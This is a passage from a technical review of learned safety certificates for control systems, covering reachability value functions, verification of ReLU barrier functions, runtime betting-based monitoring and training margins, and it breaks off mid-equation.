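In the car example, let τ = T − t be the remaining time. If τ is too short for the car to stop, V = d − vτ + 2.5τ². Since the formula already includes the distance to the wall through c = d, the network only has to learn N = −v + 2.5τ.

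Singh and colleagues tested ExactBC on four tasks. In two of them, a rimless wheel, which is a simple model of walking, must reach a steady gait, and a rocket must reach a landing pad. In the other two, a bicycle robot must avoid five obstacles, and three aircraft must avoid one another. The comparison included DeepReach and a variant called DiffModel, which uses V̂ = c + N. DiffModel also learns only a correction to c, but that correction doesn't have to be zero at t = T.

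The table shows the share of the state space that remained in the safe set after a correction for learning errors, at a safety level of 99.99%. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs.

| Task (state variables) | DeepReach | DiffModel | ExactBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimless wheel (2) | 44.1 ± 4% | 41.1 ± 1% | 51.4 ± 3% |
| Bicycle robot (5) | 41.4 ± 12.1% | 35.4 ± 6.2% | 61.1 ± 7.9% |
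| Rocket landing (6) | 0.4 ± 0.1% | 11.7 ± 7.1% | 33.4 ± 0.2% |
| Three aircraft (9) | 62.3 ± 7.2% | 55.1 ± 26.9% | 68.6 ± 2.1% |

DiffModel did worse than DeepReach on three of the four tasks, so ExactBC's advantage comes from the factor T − t, not merely from adding c to the output.

The bicycle results show how much a few large errors can matter. Before the correction, ExactBC captured 95% of the volume of the true unsafe region and DeepReach captured 92%. But the correction depends on the worst errors, and it left DeepReach with a much smaller safe set. Singh and colleagues suggest that the narrow gaps between obstacles made the value function hard to learn there.

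The size of the advantage is less certain. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) had already reported 33.4% for a rocket with the same landing zone and 78.2% for three vehicles with the same speed, turning limits and collision radius. Both results used ordinary DeepReach networks and the same safety level. Training settings and time horizons may have differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that a soft boundary condition does not always fail.

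With ExactBC, the time derivative of V̂ at t = T is −N, so random initial weights give V̂ an arbitrary slope there. Singh and colleagues therefore first train N to be zero at t = T. On the aircraft task, this step reduced the standard deviation between runs from 6.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

The differential equation remains a soft constraint. ExactBC fixes V̂ only at t = T, while the designer usually wants to know which states are safe at the start of the horizon, where errors have had the most time to build up. The formula allows V̂ to exceed c at these earlier times. It also requires a correct c, because ExactBC exactly reproduces any error in c, such as one from a faulty obstacle map.

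### Why the sign of an error matters

The residual r = ∂V̂/∂τ − H, where τ is again the remaining time, can be positive or negative. If the car's learned value is V + 0.5τ, then r = 0.5. With one second remaining, V̂ is half a meter too high, and every state with a true value between −0.5 and 0 is wrongly marked safe. If the learned value is V − 0.5τ instead, then r = −0.5 and V̂ is half a meter too low. The controller then avoids some safe states but never accepts an unsafe one. DeepReach and ExactBC penalize both errors equally.

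A function that equals c at τ = 0, never exceeds c and has r ≤ 0 everywhere is called a subsolution. It never exceeds the true value function, so it never marks an unsafe state as safe. If r is instead at most δ everywhere, V̂ is too high by at most δτ. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) also trains subsolutions. It shows that V̂ can be too high by b only if violations of r ≤ 0 along a trajectory add up to at least b.

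Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, train a network toward a subsolution using the formula

V̂ = c(x) − τ·softplus(N), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ).

Softplus is always positive, so V̂ equals c at τ = 0 and stays below c at every earlier time. The formula therefore enforces this upper bound exactly, along with the condition in ExactBC. The condition on r is still soft, since it is enforced through the main loss, which penalizes r only where it is above −ε. The margin ε leaves room for small training errors.

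A function that marks every state as unsafe could satisfy this loss. ConDR therefore adds a term that is small only if r is close to −ε or V̂ is close to c at each point. A third term, with a lower weight, penalizes values of r far below −ε. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the equation with this margin lies between V − ετ and V. The proof does not cover the trained network, which satisfies the equation only approximately.

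ConDR was compared with the ExactBC version of DeepReach, which the paper calls simply "DeepReach". On a task with two aircraft and three relative state variables, ExactBC's value was too high at 34% of states and ConDR's at 4%. With six absolute variables instead, ExactBC's share rose to 53% and ConDR's fell to 0.6%.

They then used each function as a safety filter that takes over when V̂ ≤ 0. The table shows collision rates from starting points some distance from the obstacles. Some of these points may have been unsafe for any controller. The last two columns show how much of the state space each method marked as unsafe after a correction for sampled errors.

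| System (state variables) | Collisions, no filter | ExactBC | ConDR | Unsafe volume, ExactBC | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft (3) | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| Two aircraft (6) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% | 12.9% | 9.4% |
| Three vehicles (9) | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% | 37.9% | 24.7% |
| Quadrotor (13) | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 12.4% | 7.1% |

ConDR had fewer collisions on every system and needed a smaller correction. The volume comparison partly reflects ConDR's formula, because ExactBC can violate V̂ ≤ c as well as the condition on r, so its boundary has to move by twice the estimated error bound. That bound covers 99% of randomly sampled points, so the corrected sets are estimates and are not proven safe.

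Some collisions also began at states that a grid solver had confirmed as safe. In the three-variable task, against a pursuer that always turned toward the other aircraft, ConDR had no collisions from these states and ExactBC had a collision rate of 4.6%. In the six-variable task, the rate was 2.1% for ConDR and 3.4% for ExactBC.

A designer could also reduce collisions by shifting ExactBC's boundary outward, so Givens and colleagues checked whether ConDR improves on that. They moved each method's boundary until it marked fewer than 1% of the unsafe states as safe. With three variables, ConDR then marked 8.82% of the space as unsafe and ExactBC marked 9.00%. With six variables, ConDR marked 7.63% and ExactBC 7.60%, so ConDR's boundary was no better placed than a shifted ExactBC boundary.

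Much of the improvement came from the exact condition V̂ ≤ c. Adding only this condition to ExactBC reduced the collision rate on the three-variable task from 4.6% to 1.9%, and removing it from ConDR raised the rate from 0 to 9.0%.

Caution alone does not make a filter safe. In one version, trained with only the one-sided loss and no margin, the network marked every state as unsafe, so the filter was always in control. The collision rate was 34.8%, about twice the 17.8% without a filter. The filter chooses its maneuvers from the gradient of V̂, which can be misleading even when V̂ is negative everywhere.

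### Corrections after training

An engineer can also correct a value function without retraining it. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, simulate the controller that V̂ produces and define

δ = the largest V̂ among starting states from which that controller fails.

They then accept only states with V̂ > δ. The controller succeeds from all of these states, so they are truly safe.

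This correction applies the worst error to every state. Suppose the car's speed is at most 20 m/s and the learned value is V̂ = d − v²/20. Following the gradient still produces full braking, which is the correct control, but the car crashes whenever d ≤ v²/10. The largest learned value among the crashing states is 20 meters, at v = 20 and d = 40. Requiring V̂ > 20 gives the right stopping distance at 20 m/s. At 2 m/s, however, the same threshold requires more than 20.2 meters, although the car can stop in 0.4 meters.

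Finding the exact maximum is usually too hard, so Lin and Bansal estimate it by scenario optimization, a method based on random samples:

1. Draw N random states from those with V̂ above the current δ, starting with no threshold.
2. Simulate the controller from each one.
3. If any fail, raise δ to the largest V̂ among the failures and repeat.
4. If none fail, stop.

If the procedure stops and N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), then with probability at least 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the accepted set is unsafe. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N must be at least 75,683. One test used a deliberately undertrained network for a car avoiding an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 meters. The procedure stopped after four rounds with δ = 0.3728, so the network had predicted a clearance of 37 centimeters for a state that led to a collision.

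A single failure with a high V̂ can remove most of the safe set. The 2023 paper therefore allows some failures. If k of N random states from a chosen set fail, the guarantee holds for any ε that satisfies

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i states from N. For the three-vehicle problem, accepting some failures increased the safe set from 56% to 81% of the state space. The guaranteed safety level fell from 99.999% to 99.974%, which means that the permitted unsafe fraction became 26 times as large.

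Lin and Bansal obtain the same bound from split conformal prediction, where the fraction of the set that is safe follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. In one example, 731 of 3,684,118 samples failed, so at least 99.979% of the set was safe with 90% confidence. They also prove that split conformal prediction in general reduces to scenario optimization, so choosing one over the other does not strengthen the guarantee.

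These probabilities, like the coverage that Thind and colleagues measured, refer to random points, and failures may be more common near the edge of the accepted set. For example, if 0.01% of the set is unsafe and all of those states lie in an outer layer that makes up 1% of the set, then 1% of the layer is unsafe. The guarantee also relies on an accurate simulator and does not cover worst-case disturbances.

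Better learned values need a smaller correction. Lin and Bansal retrained networks to predict the lowest clearance that the networks' own controllers achieved in simulation, giving underestimates of clearance a thousandth of the weight of overestimates. At a safety level of 99.99%, this raised the safe share from 78.2% to 80% for the vehicles and from 33.4% to 36.6% for the rocket. For a rocket that also had to avoid no-go zones, the share rose from 0% to 19%.

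Later work uses similar corrections. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies a probabilistic certificate to states from which a robot can reach a goal without a collision. *HJ-Gauss* (2026), which estimates values by random sampling, leaves a state undetermined if its estimated value is no farther from zero than the total error bound. With a chosen probability, the estimated values of all other states have the correct sign.

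### Error bounds at every point

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, replace probabilities with a proof. If the boundary error is below ε₁ and the equation's residual is below ε₂ at every point, the true value satisfies

|V̂(x, t) − V(x, t)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

A state is certainly safe if V̂ exceeds this bound and certainly unsafe if V̂ is below minus the bound. ExactBC's formula would make ε₁ zero, but this would remove little of the total in Solanki and colleagues' experiment, because they assigned only 5% of the permitted error to ε₁. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions of Lyapunov and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman* (2026) derives bounds from residuals for two related types of equation.

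CARe proves the two inequalities with a solver that searches all states and times for a counterexample. If the solver finds one, training continues with extra samples near it. The main test was a double integrator, a system with position and velocity as its state and acceleration as its input. The network had one hidden layer of 16 neurons. Proving total error bounds of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.243 took 1,367, 2,735 and 5,537 seconds, respectively. The attempt to prove the next target, 0.2187, failed. An error of 0.243 is large here because the function that defines the initial set has a minimum of only −0.5.

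### Verified safe sets

In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) verify only discrete-time versions of the two control barrier function conditions, for the set where V̂ ≥ 0 under a fixed controller. They do not bound the error in V̂.

They first train V̂ on the equation

V(x) = (1 − γ)c(x) + γ min{c(x), V(next state)},

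where a discount factor γ below 1 helps training converge. Discounting creates falsely safe states even if the network solves the equation perfectly. Suppose γ = 0.9, c is 1 now, and c will be −0.05 from the next step onward. The next state's value is −0.05, so the current value is 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.055. This is positive, although the system violates the constraint one step later.

The method then searches for counterexamples and trains on them. When the search finds no more, an exact verifier either proves that the conditions hold or returns another counterexample. On the double integrator, the initial safe set was larger than the true one, and the counterexamples lay near its boundary. After further training, the verified set was slightly smaller than the true one. On a robot-dog task, an earlier unverified network marked as safe a starting state that led to a collision, while the verified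 network marked it as unsafe.

Yang and colleagues obtained verified functions for nine tasks with two to six state variables. For the double integrator, fine-tuning and verification took 29 seconds, and the final proof took half a second. This is far less time than CARe needed, but the result is weaker because it establishes a safe set for one controller, not the accuracy of V̂. On the hardest tasks, the verified set contained only about 40% of the states from which the controller was actually safe.

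*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) changed how the method finds counterexamples. It uses randomized decision trees to identify whole regions where the conditions fail, then draws many training points from each region. The table compares this approach with the paper's own runs of the 2024 method. "Coverage" is the share of truly safe states that the verified set includes.

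| Task (state variables) | Coverage, 2024 method | Coverage, enumeration | Time, 2024 method | Time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle (3) | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model race car (4) | none | 61.6% | timed out | 1,729 s |
| Cart-pole (4) | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm (6) | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

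Enumeration was faster on every task, but it improved coverage substantially only on the robot arm and the race car. On the cart-pole, its box-shaped regions fit the curved boundary poorly. The times for the 2024 method varied greatly between runs. For the robot arm, Yang and colleagues had reported that fine-tuning and verification took only 859 seconds, with coverage of 40.3%, so the speedup depends partly on the settings.

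For systems with nonlinear dynamics, both papers verify a neural model of the system, and the proof applies to the real system only if the model matches it closely enough. For the race car, the verified model also assumes that the free space on each side stays constant. Clement and colleagues tested the car's safety filter in five simulated runs with varying track shapes, steering delay and disturbances. The car crashed in all five runs with the original controller and in four with the backup controller alone, but it did not crash with the filter. The filter also braked whenever the predicted state left the verified set, and the proof does not cover that braking.

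## Checking learned certificates before and during use

A verifier takes a trained network and a model of the system and tries to prove that the containment and control conditions hold at every state where they are required. It may succeed, refute the certificate by finding a state that violates a condition (a counterexample), or stop without an answer, which leaves open whether the certificate is valid.

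### Proved, refuted and undecided

Suppose a control condition for a single state variable is q(x) = x² − x + 0.3 ≥ 0 for x between 0 and 1. The lowest value of q is 0.05, at x = 0.5, so the condition holds. A simple verifier might bound each term separately. Over the whole interval, x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so bounding the terms this way shows only that q is at least −0.7.

Splitting the interval gives tighter bounds. On a piece from a to a + d, the lower bound is q(a) − d, so the piece passes if its width d is at most q(a). A piece that starts at 0 can be 0.3 wide, but the pieces around x = 0.5 can be only about 0.05 wide, so the verifier must check more pieces where the condition has less slack.

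If the constant is 0.25 instead of 0.3, the condition still holds, but its lowest value is exactly zero. The piece containing x = 0.5 then stays undecided however small it is. If the constant is 0.24, the condition fails by 0.01 at x = 0.5, and evaluating q there proves it.

### The linear pieces of a ReLU network

A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). It is on if z is positive and off if z is negative. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to one linear formula, h(x) = w·x + r. The states that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, so the network consists of many linear pieces, each with a constant gradient w.

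Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, use this structure to check a network without approximating it. Invariance depends only on what happens at h = 0, so their method examines only the pieces that meet the boundary:

1. Divide the state space into boxes and compute a lower and an upper bound on h in each. Discard every box where both bounds have the same sign, because it cannot contain the boundary.
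2. In each remaining box, find the neurons that could be either on or off and list the patterns they allow. Use linear programming to discard patterns with no point where h = 0. Then list the intersections where the remaining pieces meet on the boundary.
3. On each piece, search for a boundary state that is forbidden, or where no available input keeps h from falling. Then check the control condition at each intersection.

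The last step generally requires solving nonlinear optimization problems. But if the input has no limits and acts on the state through a constant matrix G, every piece with wᵀG ≠ 0 passes the control condition, because a large enough input can always make h rise.

### Why the kinks need their own check

At an intersection the network has a kink, where its slope changes abruptly and the derivative usually does not exist. Kinks occupy none of the volume of the state space, so random samples almost never land on them. Zhang and colleagues show with an example that they can still make a certificate invalid. The system is

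ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no limit on u, and the candidate is h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|. A ReLU network with four neurons can represent this function exactly. Its safe set is a diamond with a corner at (0, 1).

Wherever the gradient of h exists, one unit of input changes ḣ by 1 or −1, so some input satisfies the control condition there. A check of only the smooth points would therefore pass this function. But the condition requires u to be about −5 or lower just to the right of the corner, and about 5 or higher just to the left. At the corner, x₂ rises at a rate of 5 whatever the input is, so the state leaves the diamond. The state also eventually leaves from every starting point in the diamond with x₂ above 0.2.

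The exact condition at a kink is that at least one adjoining piece has an input that keeps the state in that piece without lowering h. At the corner, staying in the right-hand piece requires u ≥ 0, but keeping h from falling there requires u ≤ −5. The left-hand piece has the opposite conflict, so the verifier rejects the function.

Many kinks are harmless. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network for this system, and four of its pieces meet at the boundary point (−0.19, 2.91). A positive input lowers h on all four by 0.025 to 0.053 per unit, so one sufficiently negative input satisfies the condition on every piece.

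### Assuming a derivative at the kinks

Some verifiers avoid the problem by assigning the ReLU a slope at zero and then using the theorem for smooth functions. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, object that this is not rigorous. They explain in the extended version (2025) that the theorem requires a continuous gradient, and that choosing a slope at zero doesn't make the gradient continuous.

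A one-variable example, derived for this report, shows how a check can wrongly pass at the boundary. The function h(x) = x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and both neurons have their kink at the boundary, x = 0. Common software sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, so it computes the slope of h there as 0 instead of 1. If the system is ẋ = −1, a check at the boundary computes ḣ = 0 and passes, although the state crosses the boundary immediately. A verifier that allows for every ReLU slope between 0 and 1 at the kink would reject this case, but its bounds would be looser.

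Ren and colleagues give an exact condition that needs neither an assumed derivative nor a separate check of intersections. It applies to a system with a fixed controller, ẋ = f(x). The set h ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when

w·f(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary point of every relevant piece, including points on the piece's edges. A piece is relevant if it contains a full-dimensional part of the boundary, such as a line segment in two dimensions. The theorem assumes that h is zero only on the boundary of the set and positive throughout its interior.

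Intersections need no extra check. Because the velocity f(x) varies continuously, if the inequality holds on a piece right up to a kink, it also holds at the kink. In the diamond example, any continuous controller would have to satisfy both u ≤ −5 and u ≥ 5 at the corner, so the condition correctly fails there.

If ten pieces meet at a point, the new condition requires checking at most ten pieces rather than all 1,023 possible combinations. Ren and colleagues also argue that the earlier method has to use a stricter condition in practice than the exact one, so a valid certificate can fail. Its proofs also require a solver to find the true minimum of each nonlinear problem, which solvers do not always do.

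Their own method first uses the optimizer to look for counterexamples. A single boundary point with w·f(x) < 0 refutes the certificate, even if it is not the worst point. If the optimizer finds none and the system is nonlinear, the method uses dReal, a solver that can prove that a set of inequalities has no solution. If dReal instead reports a possible solution within its numerical tolerance, the result remains undecided.

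Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained certificates on four systems with two to six state variables. Their method proved 17 valid and refuted the other seven. The 2023 method proved five valid, left 13 undecided and ran out of memory on six. Nine of the 13 undecided certificates were valid, so a user who discarded all 13 would have discarded mostly valid ones.

### SEEV: fewer pieces and cheaper checks

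Listing the pieces takes most of the time in both methods. On one obstacle-avoidance network, it took 11,730 of the 2023 method's 11,749 seconds. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduces this time in both training and verification.

A term added to the training loss encourages nearby states close to the boundary to have similar on-off patterns, so that fewer pieces meet the boundary. For a spacecraft task with six state variables, a strong version of this term cut the number of boundary pieces from 6,371 to 627 without changing the size of the certified set. In one obstacle-avoidance network, the number fell from 40 to 13, but the certified set covered about 6% less of the safe region.

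The verifier now searches along a line from a safe state to an unsafe one for a piece that meets the boundary, instead of dividing the state space into boxes. It then moves to neighboring pieces by switching one neuron at a time, and keeps those that also meet the boundary. After that, it runs simple tests before the exact ones. For example, an intersection passes if h does not fall there when the input is zero. In nine of the 11 networks in the paper's speed comparison, the separate stage for intersections took no measurable time.

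SEEV was faster than the 2023 method on all 11 networks. On a two-variable benchmark called Darboux, it checked a network with two layers of 512 neurons in 3.3 seconds, compared with 631 seconds for the 2023 method. On an eight-variable system, it finished in at most 22.4 seconds, while the 2023 method ran for more than three hours.

The table shows some of the largest networks from each paper. The times come from different computers and differently trained networks, so they indicate only what was feasible. Ren and colleagues did not compare their method with SEEV.

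| Method | System (state variables) | Hidden layers | Boundary pieces | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Darboux (2) | 512, 512 | 1,150 | 620 s | proved |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Obstacle avoidance (3) | 64, 64 | 6,545 | 3.3 hours | proved |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Spacecraft (6) | 32 neurons each | 207,405 | 3.9 hours | proved |
| SEEV | Spacecraft (6) | four of 8 | 4,918 | 60 s | proved |
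| Ren and colleagues | Complex (3) | 96, 96 | 15,558 | 5.5 hours | proved |
| Ren and colleagues | Decay (6) | 12, 12 | 7,728 | 8.6 hours | refuted |

The number of state variables affects checking time more than the number of neurons does. The last network in the table has 24 neurons, but it took about 50 times as long to check as the Darboux network with 1,024.

### Linear bound propagation

Exact enumeration depends on the network being piecewise linear, so it does not work for smooth activation functions such as tanh. Vertovec and colleagues use bounds instead. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and treat each one as follows:

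1. Pass the region through the network layer by layer to obtain two linear functions, one that is never above h in the region and one that is never below it. Do the same for the gradient of h.
2. Bound the system's dynamics by a linear approximation plus a limit on its error.
3. Combine these into a linear lower bound on the control condition. A linear function is lowest at a corner, so if the bound is non-negative at every corner, the condition holds throughout the region.
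4. If this fails, use the opposite bounds to look for a definite violation. If that also fails, split the region along its longest edge and try again.

The method can skip checking the control condition wherever the upper bound on h is negative, because the condition applies only inside the certified set. It can also process many regions at once on a GPU.

Vertovec and colleagues tested their method on six tanh networks for systems with two to four state variables and proved all six valid. The proofs took between 1.7 seconds and 36 minutes on a modest GPU. dReal proved two of the networks valid in 635 and 1,820 seconds, compared with 1.7 and 5.8 seconds for their method, and ran out of time on two others.

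The difficulty of verifying a network depended more on the system than on the network's size. Networks with two layers of 64 neurons needed from 1,432 to about three million regions, while the largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, needed only 9,142. The regions were smallest where h or the control condition was close to zero, as in the example of q(x). None of the six networks had a violation, so the small regions indicate that the conditions were harder to prove there, not that the networks were wrong.

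### Monotone systems with thousands of variables

Both approaches require much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, avoid much of this computation for monotone systems that move in discrete steps. In these systems, increasing a state variable or an input never decreases any state variable at the next step. In many traffic models, for example, more cars on the roads now never lead to fewer cars later.

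The method also requires that every state larger than an unsafe one is unsafe. A car approaching a wall meets both requirements if its state consists of its speed and its position along the road. If two cars brake equally, the one that starts farther along and faster stays farther along and faster, and every position beyond the wall is unsafe. A robot avoiding an obstacle in the middle of a room does not meet the second requirement, because positions past the obstacle are safe.

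Alavi and colleagues prove that, under these two requirements, the system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate. With the sign convention used here, this is a function h that never increases as the state gets larger.

Monotonicity lets one simulation cover a whole box of states. The box's top corner is its largest state, so the next state from there is at least as large as the next state from any other point in the box. The value of h after the step is therefore lowest when the step starts from the top corner. If that value is non-negative, h is also non-negative after a step from any other point in the box. If the inputs are disturbances, the simulation uses the largest one.

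Most of the set's interior needs no separate check, because when an interior state lies below some boundary state in every variable, the boundary state has the worse outcome. The proof therefore only has to cover a finite number of boxes at the boundary. Under certain assumptions about how the method divides the state space, the number of simulations grows linearly with the number of variables.

The method needs a simulator but no formula for the dynamics. It certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000, while competing methods either failed to converge or ran out of memory. It gives a proof only if its training and refinement procedure finishes successfully, so an unsuccessful run does not show that the system is unsafe. Systems that are not monotone can often be rewritten as larger monotone ones, so the method may apply to them too.

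### Where refuted certificates failed

Studies of exact verification report many more proofs than failures, and they give few details about the failures.

| Study | Failure | Location | Size of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 2 of 4 networks failed containment | boundary overlapped the unsafe region | not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | a fixed controller failed with a valid network | h = 0.0033 | h fell at a rate of 1.30 |
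| Ren and colleagues | 7 of 24 networks failed invariance | on h = 0 | not reported |
| SEEV | 23 of 24 training runs ended without a certificate | not reported | not reported |
| Vertovec and colleagues | none of 6 networks failed | – | – |

None of these studies measures how far its counterexamples lay from the boundary. For the seven certificates that Ren and colleagues refuted, the distance is zero because their invariance check searches only points where h = 0. These results therefore show that the networks' errors at the boundary were large enough to make the proof fail, but not that they were larger there than elsewhere.

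In the 2023 study, two networks whose training was stopped early, after three and five passes through the data, failed the containment check, while the two fully trained networks passed. All 25 networks that the study then checked for invariance on the Darboux, obstacle-avoidance and spacecraft tasks passed. A spacecraft network with tanh activations had a safety violation, but the paper does not report where it occurred or how large it was.

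dReal rejected an obstacle-avoidance network at a state where h = 0.0033 because a particular steering controller made h fall there at a rate of 1.30. At that rate, h would reach zero in about 0.003 seconds. With no steering, however, h would have risen slightly. The counterexample showed that the network failed when paired with that controller, but the network itself was a valid control barrier function, and a safety filter could have used it to correct the controller.

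In Ren and colleagues' study, two of the four learned certificates were refuted even for a simple system called Decay. Every state in Decay moves straight toward the origin, so any ball around the origin is invariant and a valid certificate is easy to write by hand. At the counterexamples, h must fall as the state moves toward the origin, so the learned boundary bends inward and a path to the origin leaves the certified set.

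Most of the networks that failed in that study were among the larger ones. In the two-variable system, for example, the network with one layer of 128 neurons and the one with two layers of 96 both failed, while all five smaller networks passed. But a three-variable network with two layers of 64 neurons failed, and one with two layers of 96 passed. With only one network of each size, chance could explain the pattern.

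SEEV reports that only 1 of 24 training runs produced a certificate within 50 passes through the data when the training data contained no counterexamples, compared with 12 of 24 when counterexamples were added. A failed run does not necessarily mean that the verifier rejected the network. The network could also have misclassified sample states or needed more training.

Learned reachability functions provide a rare measurement of the size of an error. Lin and Bansal's undertrained network assigned a clearance of 37 centimeters to a collision state, which shows that a dangerous state can lie well inside a learned safe set.

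### What a proof leaves out

Zhang and colleagues' proofs assume that f and g are known exactly, that the controller observes the true state, and that it can change the input continuously. Each assumption can fail in a real system, even if the proofs are correct. The following calculations were derived for this report.

A verifier accepts a certificate even if ḣ is zero at the boundary, which leaves no margin for model error. If the gradient of h has length 2 and the true velocity differs from the model by 0.05, ḣ can be 0.1 lower than calculated. To cover this error, the verifier would have to prove that the calculated ḣ is at least 0.1 on the boundary.

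A constant sensor error shifts the effective boundary, just as a constant error in the barrier function h does. Near a kink, even a tiny sensor error can make the filter use the wrong gradient. For example, on the diamond's upper edge, a reading of x₁ = −0.001 instead of 0.001 flips the direction in which the filter pushes the input.

A robot that moves at 2 m/s and updates its input every 0.02 seconds travels 4 centimeters between updates. It can cross several small linear pieces of the learned barrier function in that time, but its input satisfies the barrier condition only for the piece where it started.

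**Changed dynamics.** The function h = d − v²/10 is exact for the car that brakes at 5 m/s². If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 meters instead of 40. At 45 meters from the wall, h is still 5, but the car will hit it at about 6 m/s even with full braking.

A designer can verify the conditions for a range of models and sensor errors instead of just one of each. This usually makes the certified set smaller, and the proof still covers only the chosen range.

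### Testing a certificate while the system runs

An operator can also use measurements to test whether a certificate still holds. If the system has no random disturbances, a single violation of the control condition that is too large to be sensor error shows that the certificate or its model is wrong. With random disturbances, a single fall in h may be chance, so certificates for such systems often restrict the average change instead. For example, a certificate might require that, from any state, h does not fall on average over the next step.

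Sequential statistics offers a way to test this requirement by betting against it. The operator starts with an imaginary 1 dollar and, before each step, bets part of it that h will fall. Let D be the amount by which h then falls, with a negative D for a rise, and let m be the largest possible change in one step. The new wealth is

W_new = W(1 + sD/m),

where s, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the wealth at stake. In work where the barrier value increases with danger, the same bet is on a rise.

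If the certificate's requirement is true, the average of D is at most zero at every step, so the bettor cannot expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, however long the test runs. An alarm set at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of being triggered falsely over the system's lifetime. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after every step, would almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

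Suppose h changes by 0.01 at each step and the operator stakes half of the current wealth. The wealth grows by half after each fall and drops by half after each rise. If falls and rises are equally likely, the average factor is exactly 1. If the dynamics have changed so that h falls 75% of the time, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.13 per step on average, and the wealth reaches 20 dollars after about 23 steps. With a stake of 10%, this takes about 66 steps. The false-alarm bound holds only if the operator chooses each stake before seeing the result.

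An alarm is evidence against the certificate, because the observed motion would be unlikely if the certificate's requirement were true. It is not a prediction of harm. In the example with the larger stake, h has fallen by only about 0.11 when the alarm sounds, so a system that started at h = 0.5 is still far from the boundary and may never reach it. The alarm also does not show whether the network was wrong from the start, a sensor has drifted or the dynamics have changed. Even so, the operator can no longer rely on the guarantee and could switch to a backup controller while looking for the cause.

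The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. The test uses only the states the system visits, so it can miss a flaw in a part of the boundary the system has not yet approached. It also needs time to collect evidence. With a stake of one half, the wealth takes at least eight steps to reach 20 dollars, so the test cannot warn of a failure that happens sooner.

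## Training and repair methods aimed at boundary errors

When a certificate fails verification, the designer has to train a better one. The usual training loss sums violations of the certificate's conditions at sample points, which makes those conditions soft constraints on the network's weights. Several methods change the margins in this loss, the points or sets it covers, or the function the network learns.

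### Why zero loss is not a proof

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, train a small controller network together with its barrier certificate h. With the sign convention used here, their loss adds up three penalties:

- max(0, ε₁ − h(x)) at sampled starting states
- max(0, ε₂ + h(x)) at sampled unsafe states
- max(0, ε₃ − ḣ(x)) at samples where |h(x)| ≤ ε₄

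The loss is zero if h is at least ε₁ at the sampled starting states, at most −ε₂ at the sampled unsafe states, and rising at a rate of at least ε₃ at the samples near the boundary. The margins ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ can be zero. The width ε₄ of the band around the boundary must be positive, because a sample almost never lies exactly on the boundary.

Training can reach zero loss without checking the states between samples, and few samples may lie near the boundary. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a grid of 256 × 256 samples for a car's distance from a line and its heading. The grid lines for distance were 0.047 apart, and ε₄ was 0.01. Suppose the boundary lies at a fixed distance from the line, and h has a slope of 1 there. The penalty on ḣ then applies only in a belt 0.02 wide. This belt would contain no samples in more than half of its possible positions, so the penalty would be zero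 however the car moved there. A steeper h would make the belt narrower.

### Margins

The car in this experiment moves at a constant speed and has to stay within 5 units of the line and within 90 degrees of its direction. Zhao and colleagues first trained with ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ all set to zero. Training succeeded, but the certificate failed verification. They then raised ε₃ to 0.01 and continued training, and the new certificate passed.

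The first certificate may still have been valid. The verifier replaced the network's activation functions with piecewise linear approximations and allowed for their error, so it could fail to prove a condition that held with little slack. The margin helps with both this problem and the gaps between samples. An oscillator's certificate passed with all three margins at zero, so a margin isn't always necessary.

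Larger margins do not always help, because ḣ depends on the system's speed as well as on its direction:

ḣ = ‖∇h‖ ‖f‖ cos θ,

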